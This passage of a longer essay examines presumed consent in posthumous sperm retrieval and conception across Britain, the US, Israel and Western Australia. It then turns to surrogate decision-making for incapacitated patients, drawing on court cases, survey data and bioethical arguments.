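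A family therefore has to ask, and a hospital has to answer, before anyone has looked through the man's letters or talked to his friends. Once frozen, the sperm keeps for decades, so the decision about using it can wait. This makes it tempting to allow retrieval on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence before use. The sociologist Yael Hashiloni-Dolev describes Israeli practice as "Retrieve first, ask legal questions later" in +972 Magazine's *'Survival of the nation'*, which strongly opposes the practice.

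The two-stage approach has drawbacks, though. Retrieval is an operation on the genitals of someone who gets no medical benefit from it and may still be alive when it happens. It also makes it harder for a judge to refuse permission at the second stage, because refusing means telling a mother that the clinic must destroy her son's last living cells or keep them forever. Without retrieval, the judge would only have to tell her that it is too late.

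Many hospitals have no rule for either stage. *Policy on Posthumous Sperm Retrieval*, a survey of leading American academic medical centres, found that only 11 of the 41 it had information on had a policy. Four of those required the man's written consent, and six accepted verbal or inferred consent.

### Britain's requirement of written consent

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 requires written consent and, since 2008, a signature. Anyone who agrees to store sperm, eggs or embryos must state what should happen to the stored material if they die. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, reminds clinics in *Consent and the posthumous use of gametes* that storing sperm without written consent is a criminal offence.

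Diane Blood's case was the first major test of the rule. Her husband Stephen fell into a coma with meningitis in 1995, while the couple were trying for a baby. Doctors took sperm from him at her request, and he died without signing anything. She said they had talked about her using his sperm if he died, but the HFEA refused to let her use it in Britain or take it abroad. In 1997 the Court of Appeal agreed that treatment in Britain would be unlawful, but held that the HFEA had not properly considered her right under European law to get medical treatment in another member state. The HFEA then let her take the sperm to Belgium, and she had two sons. The case left the requirement of written consent intact, because she won on a rule about cross-border services.

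Two decades later, a judge found a way around it in *Y v A Healthcare NHS Trust*. The man in the case, known as Z, was 46 and had a two-year-old son. He and his wife had struggled to conceive again and booked their first fertility treatment for 16 July 2018. According to the case note *Y v A Healthcare Trust and the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the clinic had given them forms covering the use of their sperm and eggs in life and after death, and they had discussed their options at length but never signed. Days before the appointment, Z suffered catastrophic injuries in a motorcycle accident.

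On 12 July his wife asked the court to declare that retrieval was lawful and in his best interests, and to order that somebody else sign the storage form for him, as Mental Health Law Online's *Y v A Healthcare NHS Trust [2018] EWCOP 18* records. Mrs Justice Knowles agreed under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs decisions for adults who can't decide for themselves. The 1990 Act already let a person too ill to sign direct someone else to do it, but Z couldn't direct anyone. The signature therefore recorded the court's conclusion about what he wanted. That conclusion was well supported, because he had been about to start treatment and had discussed what should happen if he died.

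The parents of a man known as X made a similar request in 2022, after he collapsed with almost no prospect of regaining consciousness. They proposed to raise a child carried by his girlfriend, but the court had no evidence from her, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Re X (Catastrophic injury: Collection and storage of sperm)*. X's father said his son was devoted to his family and wanted to be a father. Mr Justice Poole refused the request. According to 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers, he distinguished a wish to be "a living, caring father" from a wish for doctors to collect sperm from a dying man for use after his death. X had never said anything about the latter.

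The outcomes differed largely because of the evidence about what each man wanted. Z had considered fertility treatment in detail with the woman making the request, while X had said only what many young men say.

In *Jennings v HFEA* (2022), Mrs Justice Theis went further and inferred consent to use. Fern-Marie Choya died in February 2019 while eighteen weeks pregnant with twins, after years of IVF. One embryo made from her egg and her husband's sperm was still in storage, and her husband, Ted Jennings, wanted a surrogate to carry it. Choya had not consented to this in writing. The men's form had a box that let a partner use the couple's embryos after the man's death, and Choya had ticked it when she filled in her husband's form. The women's form had no such box, only an instruction for women to ask the clinic if they wanted their embryos used in "someone else's treatment" after they died.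 Choya would have had to work out that this phrase covered her own husband, and then request a separate surrogacy form written for living women.

Theis concluded that Choya had not had a fair opportunity to consent in writing and would have consented if given one. The couple had been keeping the embryo for a surrogate in case the last round of IVF failed. On three earlier forms, Choya had let the clinic use her embryos for training if she died, but on the last one, with so few left, she did not. During the pregnancy she had insisted that doctors save the twins if they had to choose between them and her. Her four sisters and a close friend supported her husband's account. Theis relied on the Human Rights Act to read an exception into the 1990 Act for cases like this, and allowed Jennings to use the embryo.

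The HFEA had objected that the couple never discussed using the embryo after Choya's death, and that it required a signature so that courts wouldn't have to guess. The objection has some force, because saving twins who already exist is different from starting a pregnancy with a surrogate after the mother has died. Choya's plan for a surrogate also assumed that she would be there to raise the child. Still, the evidence about Choya's wishes was much closer to the question than the evidence about X's. She had already helped create this embryo with this man in order to have a child, and the design of the form had kept her from answering.

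The Kerala High Court reached a similar result in September 2026 for a 43-year-old widow. According to Thomas, in *Kerala HC grants relief to woman denied use of frozen embryos*, her hospital had failed to get proper consent about what should happen to the couple's frozen embryos if either spouse died, but the court found that her husband had clearly meant the embryos to be used rather than destroyed.

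### When the next of kin decide

Peter Zhu, a cadet at the West Point military academy, broke his neck skiing on 23 February 2019, and doctors declared him brain dead four days later. He had signed a donor card, and surgeons were due to remove his organs at three in the afternoon on 1 March. That morning his parents asked a New York court to order the hospital to retrieve his sperm as well. The court issued the order the same day and put off deciding what to do with the sperm.

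In *Matter of Zhu*, in May 2019, Judge John Colangelo gave Peter's parents control of his sperm, including for conceiving a child. Peter had left no instructions, so the judge looked for his "presumed intent". Peter had told his parents that he dreamed of having several children and felt responsible for carrying on the family. He had written to a professor that he would pass the professor's stories on to his children. On a card that West Point seniors fill in about their goals, he had listed having three kids, marrying before thirty and becoming a career officer.

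All of this shows that Peter wanted to be a father, but he planned to become one while he was alive and married. Nothing in the judgment suggests that he considered having a child after his death with a woman his parents chose. The judge also relied on the donor card and on New York's rules about who may donate a dead person's organs or inherit their property, which put parents next in line when there is no spouse or child. These rules are a sensible guide to whom Peter would have trusted with a decision, but they don't show what he would have wanted his parents to decide. His parents hadn't yet decided whether to use the sperm.

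American courts follow written instructions when there are any. Colangelo cites a California case in which the court let a clinic destroy a man's sperm because he had requested it in writing, even though his widow wanted the sperm.

Western Australia separates retrieval from use more sharply than New York did. Its tissue law may allow doctors to collect sperm or eggs from a dead person if the senior next of kin agrees and there is no evidence that the person objected, much as with organs. But state rules forbid licensed fertility clinics to use them, according to the WA Department of Health's *Posthumous collection and use of gametes or embryos*. In December 2025 the state parliament passed a law that will let a surviving partner use them if certain requirements are met. It takes effect in mid-2027, according to the department's *New assisted reproductive technology and surrogacy Act for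 Western Australia from mid-2027*. Until then, a widow in Perth may be able to store her husband's sperm but can't conceive with it there.

### Israel before and after October 2023

Israel has presumed consent for partners since 2003, when its attorney general issued guidelines. The guidelines assume that a man would have wanted his partner to be able to have his child, unless he left instructions to the contrary. She doesn't have to prove this, although a court must still approve the use of the sperm. The guidelines gave the man's parents no such standing.

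Parents went to court anyway and, as Bassan describes, had to show that their son wanted children, even after his death and even with a woman who was not his partner. Judges often turned parents down, reasoning that they would have had no say over their son's reproduction if he were alive and have no absolute right to become grandparents. The evidence in successful cases varied. In 2009 a court approved a request concerning a man who had frozen sperm before dying of cancer. In 2022 another court accepted a father's testimony that his son, a soldier about to go on a dangerous operation, had asked him to make sure he had three children even if he died.

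A bill to presume every man's consent, even when his parents make the request, passed a preliminary vote in the Knesset in May 2023 but hasn't become law. The war changed practice more than the bill did. From 11 October 2023, an emergency order let hospitals retrieve sperm at parents' request without a court order, unless a partner or another relative objected. Officers who notify families of a soldier's death now also tell them about retrieval.

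By April 2026 doctors had retrieved sperm from 253 soldiers and other security personnel, 82 per cent of them at a parent's request, according to The Times of Israel. That is about a quarter of the soldiers who had died, Delaware Public Media (2026) reported. The practice was rare before the war, but in the war's first months it was roughly fifteen times as common as in the same period of earlier years, according to the BBC's *The Israelis who want grandchildren from their dead sons' sperm*.

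Parents still need a court's permission to use the sperm, and few have obtained it. A court in Eilat gave permission to the mother of Maor Eisenkot in July 2025. In April 2026 a court in Beersheba gave it to the family of Yotam Haim, a hostage whom Israeli troops had shot by mistake. Later that year a court in Rishon Lezion approved a request from the parents of a 24-year-old company commander. According to Ynetnews, he had told his father that if he didn't come back, he wanted children and trusted his parents to choose the mother, and two friends testified that he had told them much the same. The judge called these "very specific conversations".

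Shai Lavi, an Israeli scholar of law and the end of life, told +972 Magazine that courts increasingly presume consent if the dead man did not explicitly refuse. That fairly describes sperm retrieval, but the judge in Rishon Lezion required much more than the absence of a refusal before she allowed the sperm to be used. Her ruling still called the man's wish "presumed", though in this report's terms it was closer to express consent, since witnesses reported that he had stated it.

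Even good evidence of a man's wishes may not be enough. In October 2026 the Israeli news site Walla reported that a young man who died of cancer had left the decision about his sperm to his parents, but a court rejected their plan because it would create a "triple parenthood" that Israeli law doesn't recognize.

### What people say they would want

Kelton Tremellen, a fertility doctor, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu defended presumed consent in *A discussion supporting presumed consent for posthumous sperm procurement and conception* (2015). They argue that the welfare of the widow and the future child should matter more than the dead man's autonomy. They add that he may even benefit, because his family line continues and his widow gets the child she wants. They also think he has a duty to let her have the sperm, unless he made clear while alive that he didn't want children. They would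 let men opt out. The legal scholar Hilary Young had also argued for presuming consent in *Presuming Consent to Posthumous Reproduction* (2014).

The duty is the weakest part of Tremellen and Savulescu's case. It resembles the duty to agree to organ donation that Ben Saunders argues for, but a donated kidney saves the life of a stranger who has no good alternative. A widow can have a child with donor sperm or a new partner. Not being able to have her husband's child is a real loss, but few people think a husband owes his wife a child even while he is alive.

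Tremellen and Savulescu's claim that most men would agree is easier to test. Hans (2014), in *Posthumous gamete retrieval and reproduction*, called random telephone numbers and asked 2,064 Americans whether they would want their spouse to be able to use their sperm or eggs after an early death. Savitsky (2025), in *Reasons for opposition to posthumous reproduction and prior consent*, surveyed 600 Jewish Israeli men in early 2024, most of whom had heard about the survey in the media. Segev and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Post-Mortem Sperm Retrieval in the Israeli General Population*, collected 511 completed questionnaires from a commercial polling panel.

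| Survey | Who answered | Who would use the sperm or eggs | Yes | No | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans | US men aged 18–44 | Spouse | 70% | 30% no or unsure | |
| Hans | US women aged 18–44 | Spouse | 58% | 42% no or unsure | |
| Savitsky | 312 Israeli men in relationships | Partner | 49% | 37% | 14% unsure |
| Savitsky | 507 Israeli men with living parents | Parents | 38% | 47% | 14% unsure |
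| Segev and colleagues | Israelis married or in relationships | Not specified | 57% | 24% | 7% if parents wanted it, 12% other |
| Segev and colleagues | Single Israelis | Not specified | 18% | 42% | 33% if parents wanted it, 7% other |

A survey of the whole population is a poor guide to what people who haven't recorded a decision think about organ donation, because many willing donors have already registered. This problem is much smaller for posthumous conception, since hardly anybody has recorded a wish about it. Surveys may even understate support among men whose widows ask to conceive, because a widow is less likely to ask if she knows her husband would have hated the idea.

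If the two mistakes are equally bad, these numbers support presuming consent when a partner asks. If everyone in Hans's survey who didn't say yes counts as a no, presuming consent is the better policy for men unless conceiving against a man's wishes is more than 2.3 times as bad as refusing a conception he would have wanted. In Savitsky's survey, excluding the men who were unsure, that threshold is only 1.35. For requests by parents it falls to 0.81, so presuming consent would lead to more mistakes than it avoids.

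Savitsky asked men whether they would *want* their partner to use their sperm, but only whether they would *agree* to their parents using it. Fewer men said yes to their parents, and the gap is more striking because agreeing to something is easier than wanting it.

A third of the single people in Segev's survey would have agreed if their parents wanted it. Together with the 18 per cent who were interested themselves, they make up a narrow majority, against the 42 per cent who were not interested. It is hard to decide whether to count them. A son who would agree out of love for his parents is still agreeing for a reason of his own, which is all that David Enoch's account of hypothetical consent requires. But his answer depends entirely on how much his parents want it, and a parent who has gone to court wants it very much. Hashiloni-Dolev thinks that the young men who say yes simply don't want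 their parents to be sad.

Asking a spouse may not fill the gap the surveys leave, because spouses often misjudge each other's views on posthumous reproduction. In *Attitudes toward posthumous assisted reproduction in China*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked both partners in 216 couples having IVF to give their own view and predict the other's, while researchers stood beside them to stop them from conferring. Husbands were right about their wives 58 per cent of the time, and wives were right about their husbands 61 per cent of the time. Since 52 per cent of the wives approved, the husbands would have been right 52 per cent of the time if they had all guessed yes. These couples were trying to have a child together, so they had more reason than most to have discussed the question.

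Many people who support posthumous conception still want consent to be required. IOL reported that in a survey of 1,049 people aged 18 to 75, close to half thought a person should be able to request retrieval from a dead or dying partner, but 70 per cent of these supporters said written consent should be mandatory. The high rate of approval in Hans's survey therefore doesn't show whether the same people would accept a rule that didn't require their permission.

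### Wanting children and wanting them after death

In X's case, Mr Justice Poole gave the main argument against presuming consent. People who say they want children are usually thinking of holding them, teaching them and watching them grow up, and a dead man can do none of these things. If that is what he wanted, his wish for children does not support conception after his death, and may even count against it.

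Hashiloni-Dolev and the legal scholar Zvi Triger interviewed young Israeli men about the use of their sperm after death. Some were willing. Others hoped their partner would start a family with another man, and would want her to use their sperm only if she couldn't. Still others were disgusted by the thought of their parents finding a stranger to bear their child. According to Bassan, the researchers concluded that the default should be the reverse of Israel's, since most men would not want a child after their death unless it was essential to the people they left behind. Interviews can't establish proportions as a large survey can, but they show the conditions and feelings that a yes or no answer can leave out.

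Some men want a genetic descendant they will never meet. The company commander said he did, so refusing would have been a mistake in his case. His case doesn't help the parents of a man who said only that he hoped to be a father someday, because men who would want a child after their death and men who wouldn't both say that.

Parents also differ from a partner because they were never part of a plan to have the child. If a couple were trying for a baby, the survivor is asking to carry out her part of their joint plan. Nearly a quarter of the men in Savitsky's survey who opposed use by their parents said that parents have no right to interfere with their son's fertility, and a few objected that they would have had no say in who the mother was. An Israeli judge similarly wrote that bereaved parents were replacing their son's wishes with their own.

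The parents' evidence is also harder to check. Friends and relatives who testify about a dead man's wishes may remember selectively even if they are honest, especially when they know their testimony will decide whether there is a grandchild. Iris Haim, Yotam's mother, noted that many families can't prove their son wanted a child after his death, particularly if he died at eighteen. She thinks courts should let parents go ahead for the sake of the living. That argument is more candid than a presumption about the son, but it means the parents' interests alone must justify the policy.

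### The child and the bereaved

The most common objection among the men in Savitsky's survey was that it is wrong to plan for a child to be an orphan. Of those who opposed use by a partner, 38 per cent gave this reason, as did 26 per cent of those who opposed use by their parents. The phrase "planned orphanhood" comes from Ruth Landau, an Israeli critic of the practice, who argues that a child's right to two living parents at conception should come before an adult's wish to have a child.

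It is hard to justify a ban on the grounds that the child would suffer. The child would not exist otherwise, so it is unclear how conception harms them, a puzzle known as the non-identity problem. Countries that let single women conceive with donor sperm already accept that a child may grow up without a father. Savitsky notes that children of continuously married parents do better on average in health and at school than children of single parents, but poverty, stress and stigma may explain much of the difference. A court could ask about money and family support in a particular case without presuming that every such child will suffer.

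A more specific worry is that the family will treat the child as a memorial. One objection in the survey was that a child is not a monument to a fallen son. The danger seems real, since some of the Israeli appeals for a mother present the future child as a living memory of a particular soldier. But the child will know who the father was and will probably have devoted grandparents, which many children of anonymous donors lack. Nobody knows yet how the children of this war will feel about it, because the first was born only in June 2025.

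Grief also affects the people who ask. Bassan contrasts an older view, that mourners need to detach themselves from the dead, with a newer one, that a continuing bond can be part of recovering. On the newer view, posthumous conception looks less like a refusal to accept the death. On either view, a widow may not know in the first week what she will want in three years. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, a professional body, therefore recommended in 2006 that a partner wait at least a year before treatment. It also called for the dead person's written consent.

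Waiting does little harm once the sperm is frozen, but it can give others time to apply pressure. Daphna Hacker, a professor of law and gender studies, worries that soldiers' parents will push young widows to have their son's child instead of starting a new life. A rule that presumes the man's consent removes one reason a widow could give for saying no.

### Why silence permits organ donation but not conception

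By statute, the British rules that let relatives authorize the removal of other tissue after death don't apply to sperm and eggs. The HFEA told the court this in X's case, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Removal of gametes from brain dead man would breach his rights* (2022).

An adult who knows England's opt-out rule for organ donation and does nothing has at least arguably agreed to donate. But hardly any man has been asked whether he objects to becoming a father after his death, so a court that presumes his consent is relying only on its own prediction of what he would have wanted.

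A mistake about consent is also worse here than in organ donation. Giving a man's kidney to a stranger against his wishes wrongs him, but conceiving a child with his sperm against his wishes also makes him somebody's father. For many people, whether to have a child, and with whom, is among their deepest commitments, and Enoch's distinction between deep and shallow refusals implies that overriding such a commitment is especially serious. Reproduction also looks like a matter of sovereignty, closer to sex than to a blood transfusion.

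A patient waiting for a heart already exists and may die without it. Refusing a posthumous conception leaves a widow or parents with a painful loss, but no one dies of it, and a child who is never conceived does not exist to be deprived of anything. In the formula from the first section, A is larger for conception than for organ donation and both R and B are probably smaller, so presuming consent to conception requires a higher probability of agreement. The surveys suggest that when parents make the request, agreement is less likely than it is for organ donation.

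Relatives also have a different role in posthumous conception. In England they can stop an organ donation but gain nothing from allowing one. With posthumous conception, the person who reports what the dead man wanted is usually the person who wants the child, so consulting the family, which limits mistakes about organ donation, can lead to mistakes about his wishes.

A man can be entirely willing to donate his organs and have no wish to become a father after his death, but the two are easily confused. Peter Zhu's donor card authorized the donation of his "organs, eyes, and tissues", and his heart went to a twelve-year-old girl. Colangelo took the card as a sign that Zhu was generous and willing to leave parts of his body for others to use, and extended that willingness to his sperm.

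A government could infer more from a man's silence if it had asked him about retrieval. In Savitsky's survey, 71 per cent of the men thought that the army should ask soldiers about retrieval before they enlist, and 78 per cent thought it should ask reservists before each period of service. Israel's army has resisted, partly because officers fear that the question would damage morale. Ukraine instead offers soldiers free sperm freezing while they are alive. A partner can use the sperm for up to three years after the man's death, but parents can't, and retrieval from the dead remains illegal, according to New Lines Magazine.

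Asking works less well for the youngest conscripts. In Savitsky's survey, the most common objection to asking them was that eighteen-year-olds are too young to understand the decision. If so, an eighteen-year-old's signature is weak evidence of what he wants, and his failure to fill in an opt-out form would be even weaker evidence.

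## How law and medicine decide for patients who cannot

Unlike a dead organ donor, a patient in a coma may wake up, and what doctors do in the meantime can still help or hurt her. Doctors look first for an advance directive, the instructions she left for her care in case she lost the ability to decide. If she left none, or it doesn't cover her situation, they turn to a surrogate, who is either someone she appointed or, in most American states, the relative who comes first on a list in state law. The surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means trying to work out what the patient would have decided. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives the example of dialysis for a comatose patient. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, the surrogate and the doctors choose what is best for her.

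Many people never write a directive, and a form about ventilators may not help a family decide about a feeding tube. Even clear wishes can be missing from the medical record or recorded wrongly. The review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2 per cent of the time.

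### Treating without consent in an emergency

In David Enoch's transfusion case, there is no time to look for the patient's directives or relatives. The emergency exception lets doctors treat her without anyone's consent. In 1914 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, unless the patient is unconscious and needs surgery before anyone can ask her.

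Section 5 of England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 has much the same effect and covers everyday care as well as emergencies. A doctor must take reasonable steps to find out whether the patient can decide for herself. He must also reasonably believe that she can't and that the treatment is in her best interests. He is then no more liable than if she had been able to consent and had done so.

In an emergency, doctors can treat a patient without consent only if the treatment is urgent. If the patient will be awake by the afternoon and the operation can wait until then, the surgeon has to wait. The treatment must also be necessary, not just convenient. In the Canadian case *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), a doctor performing a Caesarean found fibroid tumours in the mother's womb and tied her fallopian tubes to spare her the risks of another pregnancy. The court held him liable because he could have asked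 her first.

Doctors also can't rely on the exception if they know the patient has refused. In 1979 Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at an Ontario hospital after a car crash. A nurse found a card in her purse that identified her as a Jehovah's Witness who wanted no blood under any circumstances. Dr David Shulman gave her blood anyway and probably saved her life. He argued that she might have changed her mind, or signed the card without understanding the risks, but in 1990 the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld a $20,000 award against him.

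An emergency doctor usually knows nothing about what the patient would say. The exception is still easy to defend with the formula from the first section, because nearly everyone wants doctors to save their life (p is high) and the loss from wrongly holding back is death (R is enormous). Neither is usually true when someone acts for an absent person outside medicine. Where a patient's wishes are in dispute, the Mental Capacity Act lets English doctors keep her alive while somebody asks a court to decide, even if the person she appointed to decide for her has refused treatment.

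### Nancy Cruzan and the standard of proof

Emergency treatment can leave a patient alive for years in a condition she might have refused. On 11 January 1983, Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car in Jasper County, Missouri. Paramedics found her face down in a ditch and restarted her heart, but her brain had gone without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She entered a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient has reflexes but shows no sign of awareness. She could breathe on her own, and surgeons had put in a feeding tube. Experts testified that she could live another thirty years. Her parents asked the state hospital to stop feeding her, but the staff would not do so without a court's approval.

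The main evidence of Cruzan's wishes was a conversation about a year before the crash, in which she told a housemate that she would not want to live as a "vegetable", or go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally. The trial judge authorized the hospital to stop her tube feeding, but the Missouri Supreme Court reversed. It held that nobody could make this choice for her without either a formal living will or "clear and convincing" evidence of what she wanted. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Constitution allowed Missouri to require such proof.

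Clear and convincing evidence is a standard between the balance of probabilities, which decides most civil cases, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Chief Justice William Rehnquist quoted a New York definition, which requires evidence that the patient had "a firm and settled commitment" to ending life support in circumstances like their current ones. Cruzan's remarks did not meet this standard because she hadn't mentioned medical treatment or feeding tubes. Similarly, an English judge refused the request for X's sperm because X had said that he wanted to be a father but had said nothing about becoming one after his death.

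Rehnquist assumed that a conscious adult has a constitutional right to refuse food and water. An unconscious woman can't exercise that right, so somebody must exercise it for her, and a state may guard against that person getting it wrong. Some patients have no loving relatives, and court hearings about them often have nobody arguing the other side. Rehnquist didn't doubt that Cruzan's parents loved her, but he thought that even loving relatives may want treatment to end partly because they can't bear to watch it continue. He also pointed out that states refuse to enforce spoken wills, although this sometimes defeats what a dead person wanted.

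His main argument was that wrongly stopping a patient's feeding cannot be undone, whereas wrongly continuing it may later be corrected or limited by events such as a medical advance, new evidence of her wishes, a change in the law or her unexpected death. Missouri could therefore place more of the risk of error on those who wanted to stop feeding. Its rule protects patients who would have wanted to live, but it also keeps others alive for years against their wishes.

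Justice William Brennan, dissenting, argued that wrongly continuing treatment is as irreversible as wrongly stopping it. Nobody can give a patient back the years she spent in a state she would have hated, and those years also change how her family remembers her. His argument is strongest for a patient who cared a great deal about how her life would end, and weaker for one who would simply have preferred not to be a burden.

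Shalowitz and colleagues cite a national survey in which 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If the same is true of people who never made their wishes clear, three in four of them would get treatment under Missouri's rule that they would have refused. By the formula, the rule is justified only if wrongly ending such a life is more than three times as bad as wrongly prolonging it. That is much easier to believe of a patient who might recover than of one who will never be aware of anything again.

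Later in 1990, Cruzan's former co-workers came forward with their own memories of what she had said. The state withdrew from the case, and a Missouri judge found the evidence clear and convincing. Cruzan died on 26 December, nearly eight years after the crash.

### Best interests in England

The U.S. Supreme Court allowed Missouri's standard without imposing it on other states. English judges don't use it. Under section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone deciding for a patient must act in her best interests, and her wishes are part of that judgment. The Act doesn't define "best interests" because, according to its official notes, it covers such a wide range of decisions.

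The decision-maker must consider all the relevant circumstances, including whether the patient is likely to recover the ability to decide, and when. They also include her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote down while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. Where practicable, the decision-maker must consult her carers, people interested in her welfare and anyone she named. If the decision concerns life-sustaining treatment, the decision-maker must not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death. But the notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* make clear that doctors don't have to continue a treatment that isn't in her best interests.

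An English court would therefore have considered Cruzan's remark to her housemate without being bound by it. The Act does not specify how much weight such remarks should get, so two judges could hear the same one and reach different decisions.

A patient can avoid this uncertainty by refusing a treatment in advance. Doctors must obey a valid refusal that applies to the situation, even if they think the treatment would be in her best interests. If the treatment is life-sustaining, the refusal must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if her life is at risk. She can also appoint an attorney, someone with legal authority to decide for her. Unlike an American surrogate using substituted judgment, the attorney must act in her best interests. The attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document making the appointment expressly allows it. A husband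 she has not appointed cannot consent or refuse for her, although doctors should normally consult him.

In practice, English judges can come close to substituted judgment. Paul Briggs suffered a severe brain injury in a road collision in 2015. He had left no advance refusal, and his doctors wanted to continue treatment because he might have become more aware. His wife and other relatives described his values and what they thought he would have said. In December 2016 Mr Justice Charles concluded that Briggs would have refused further treatment, and held that this outweighed the strong presumption for keeping him alive. Missouri's judges in 1988 might well have found the same evidence too general.

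### How often relatives are right

Both systems depend heavily on what relatives report. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that tested how well surrogates know patients' wishes. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide, and separately asked surrogates to predict the patients' answers. One scenario involved a stroke patient who had been in a coma for months, could not breathe without a machine and was unlikely to wake. The question was whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stopped.

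Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68 per cent of the time. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss would be right half the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

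Even 68 per cent may overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes, because a surrogate can often be right without knowing anything special about the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* gives enough detail to check this for 200 pairs of patients and surrogates, who considered a clot-dissolving drug and various alternatives. The last column below shows how often someone would have been right by giving the more popular answer for every patient.

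| Choice | Surrogates were right | The more popular answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Drug or a standard randomized trial | 74% | 78.5% |

Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, where O is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each group says yes:

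κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the first row, O is 0.96 and E is about 0.951, so kappa is only 0.18. Five of the 200 patients would have refused the drug, and only one of their five surrogates predicted the refusal. Five patients are too few to generalize from, but patients with unusual wishes most need somebody who knows them. Results like these are part of the case for software that predicts patients' preferences.

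*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can check a decision with a patient who is unconscious or has since died. If she recovers, her view may have changed, so her answer still doesn't show what she would have said before. The hypothetical scenarios used in such tests show only whether a relative knows what the patient says today, usually about a condition neither has experienced. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and have complicated medical facts to absorb. But surrogates may sometimes do better, because they can see the patient's actual condition and question the doctors.

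Later studies haven't changed the picture much. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano et al., 2024) found that surrogates' predictions had a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with about half the results between 64 and 75 per cent. The median combines tests of different things, including treatment choices and broader values. The newer review includes more encouraging evidence about conversation. In one study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life care with the surrogate in detail. A much larger study, of 2,750 pairs, found that planning made surrogates less likely to say they were unsure but no less likely to be wrong. A detailed conversation probably improves accuracy more than a form or a passing remark, but the evidence is mixed.

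Couples may also see little need to talk. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 667 Swiss adults aged fifty and over whose partners had answered the same questions. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Depending on the question, between 35 and 81 per cent gave the right answer. Confident people were somewhat more accurate, but 42 per cent of them were wrong about whether their partner cared about choosing where to die.

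Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, had 90 pairs of relatives rank 47 statements about the end of life and found that relatives were poor at predicting a person's broader outlook. This weakens the argument that surrogates know the person even if they can't predict particular treatments. Surrogates may predict poorly partly because their own wishes influence them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside.

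### When the patient seems content

Even when a patient's past wishes are clear, they can conflict with how she feels now. In 1991 a medical student named Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed mystery novels, although her place in the book jumped from day to day, and she painted the same picture again and again. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

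Ronald Dworkin used Margo's case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Dworkin thought that treating her would violate her autonomy. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of a good meal, from critical interests, such as raising one's children well or doing worthwhile work. A person's critical interests depend on her own view of what makes her life a success, and autonomy is the right to shape a life around that view. Margo can no longer form such a view, so nothing she does now cancels her earlier one, a principle Dworkin called "precedent autonomy".

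This is consistent with Dworkin's attack on hypothetical contracts, because Margo's refusal is a decision she actually made. He accepted that doctors might still find it unforgivable to let such a happy woman die, but he insisted that keeping her alive would override her autonomy.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many take each day as it comes. She also thought Margo's directive was a poor example of an autonomous choice. A patient who refuses surgery can hear from her doctor what will happen and change her mind. Margo signed years in advance, perhaps with a frightening and mistaken picture of dementia, and lost the ability to reconsider before she could learn that she would be happy. Dresser also raised the possibility that severe dementia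 preserves so little memory and character that the woman with pneumonia is not the person who signed.

The argument from identity has implausible consequences. If Margo is a new person, she doesn't own the old Margo's house or savings, and her children are strangers. The objection about ignorance is better, but it is weaker against someone who nursed her own mother through Alzheimer's before writing the directive. In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took an intermediate position, arguing that many people with moderate dementia still value things, rather than merely enjoy them, even when they can't plan how to act on those values. On her view, doctors should ask what Margo still cares about before deciding that her old values are the only ones she has.

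In Richard Brandt's example, a boy who wanted a roller-coaster ride at fifty outgrew the wish. Margo never outgrew the wish in her directive, because illness took away her ability to hold or reject it. Her directive is therefore better evidence of a lasting commitment than the boy's wish. But unlike the dead, she has a life that she enjoys and can still lose. Dworkin better explains what she decided, while Dresser gives the stronger reason to hesitate before carrying it out. English law allows some hesitation, since an advance refusal is invalid if the patient has done anything clearly inconsistent with its remaining her fixed decision.

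### How much leeway patients want

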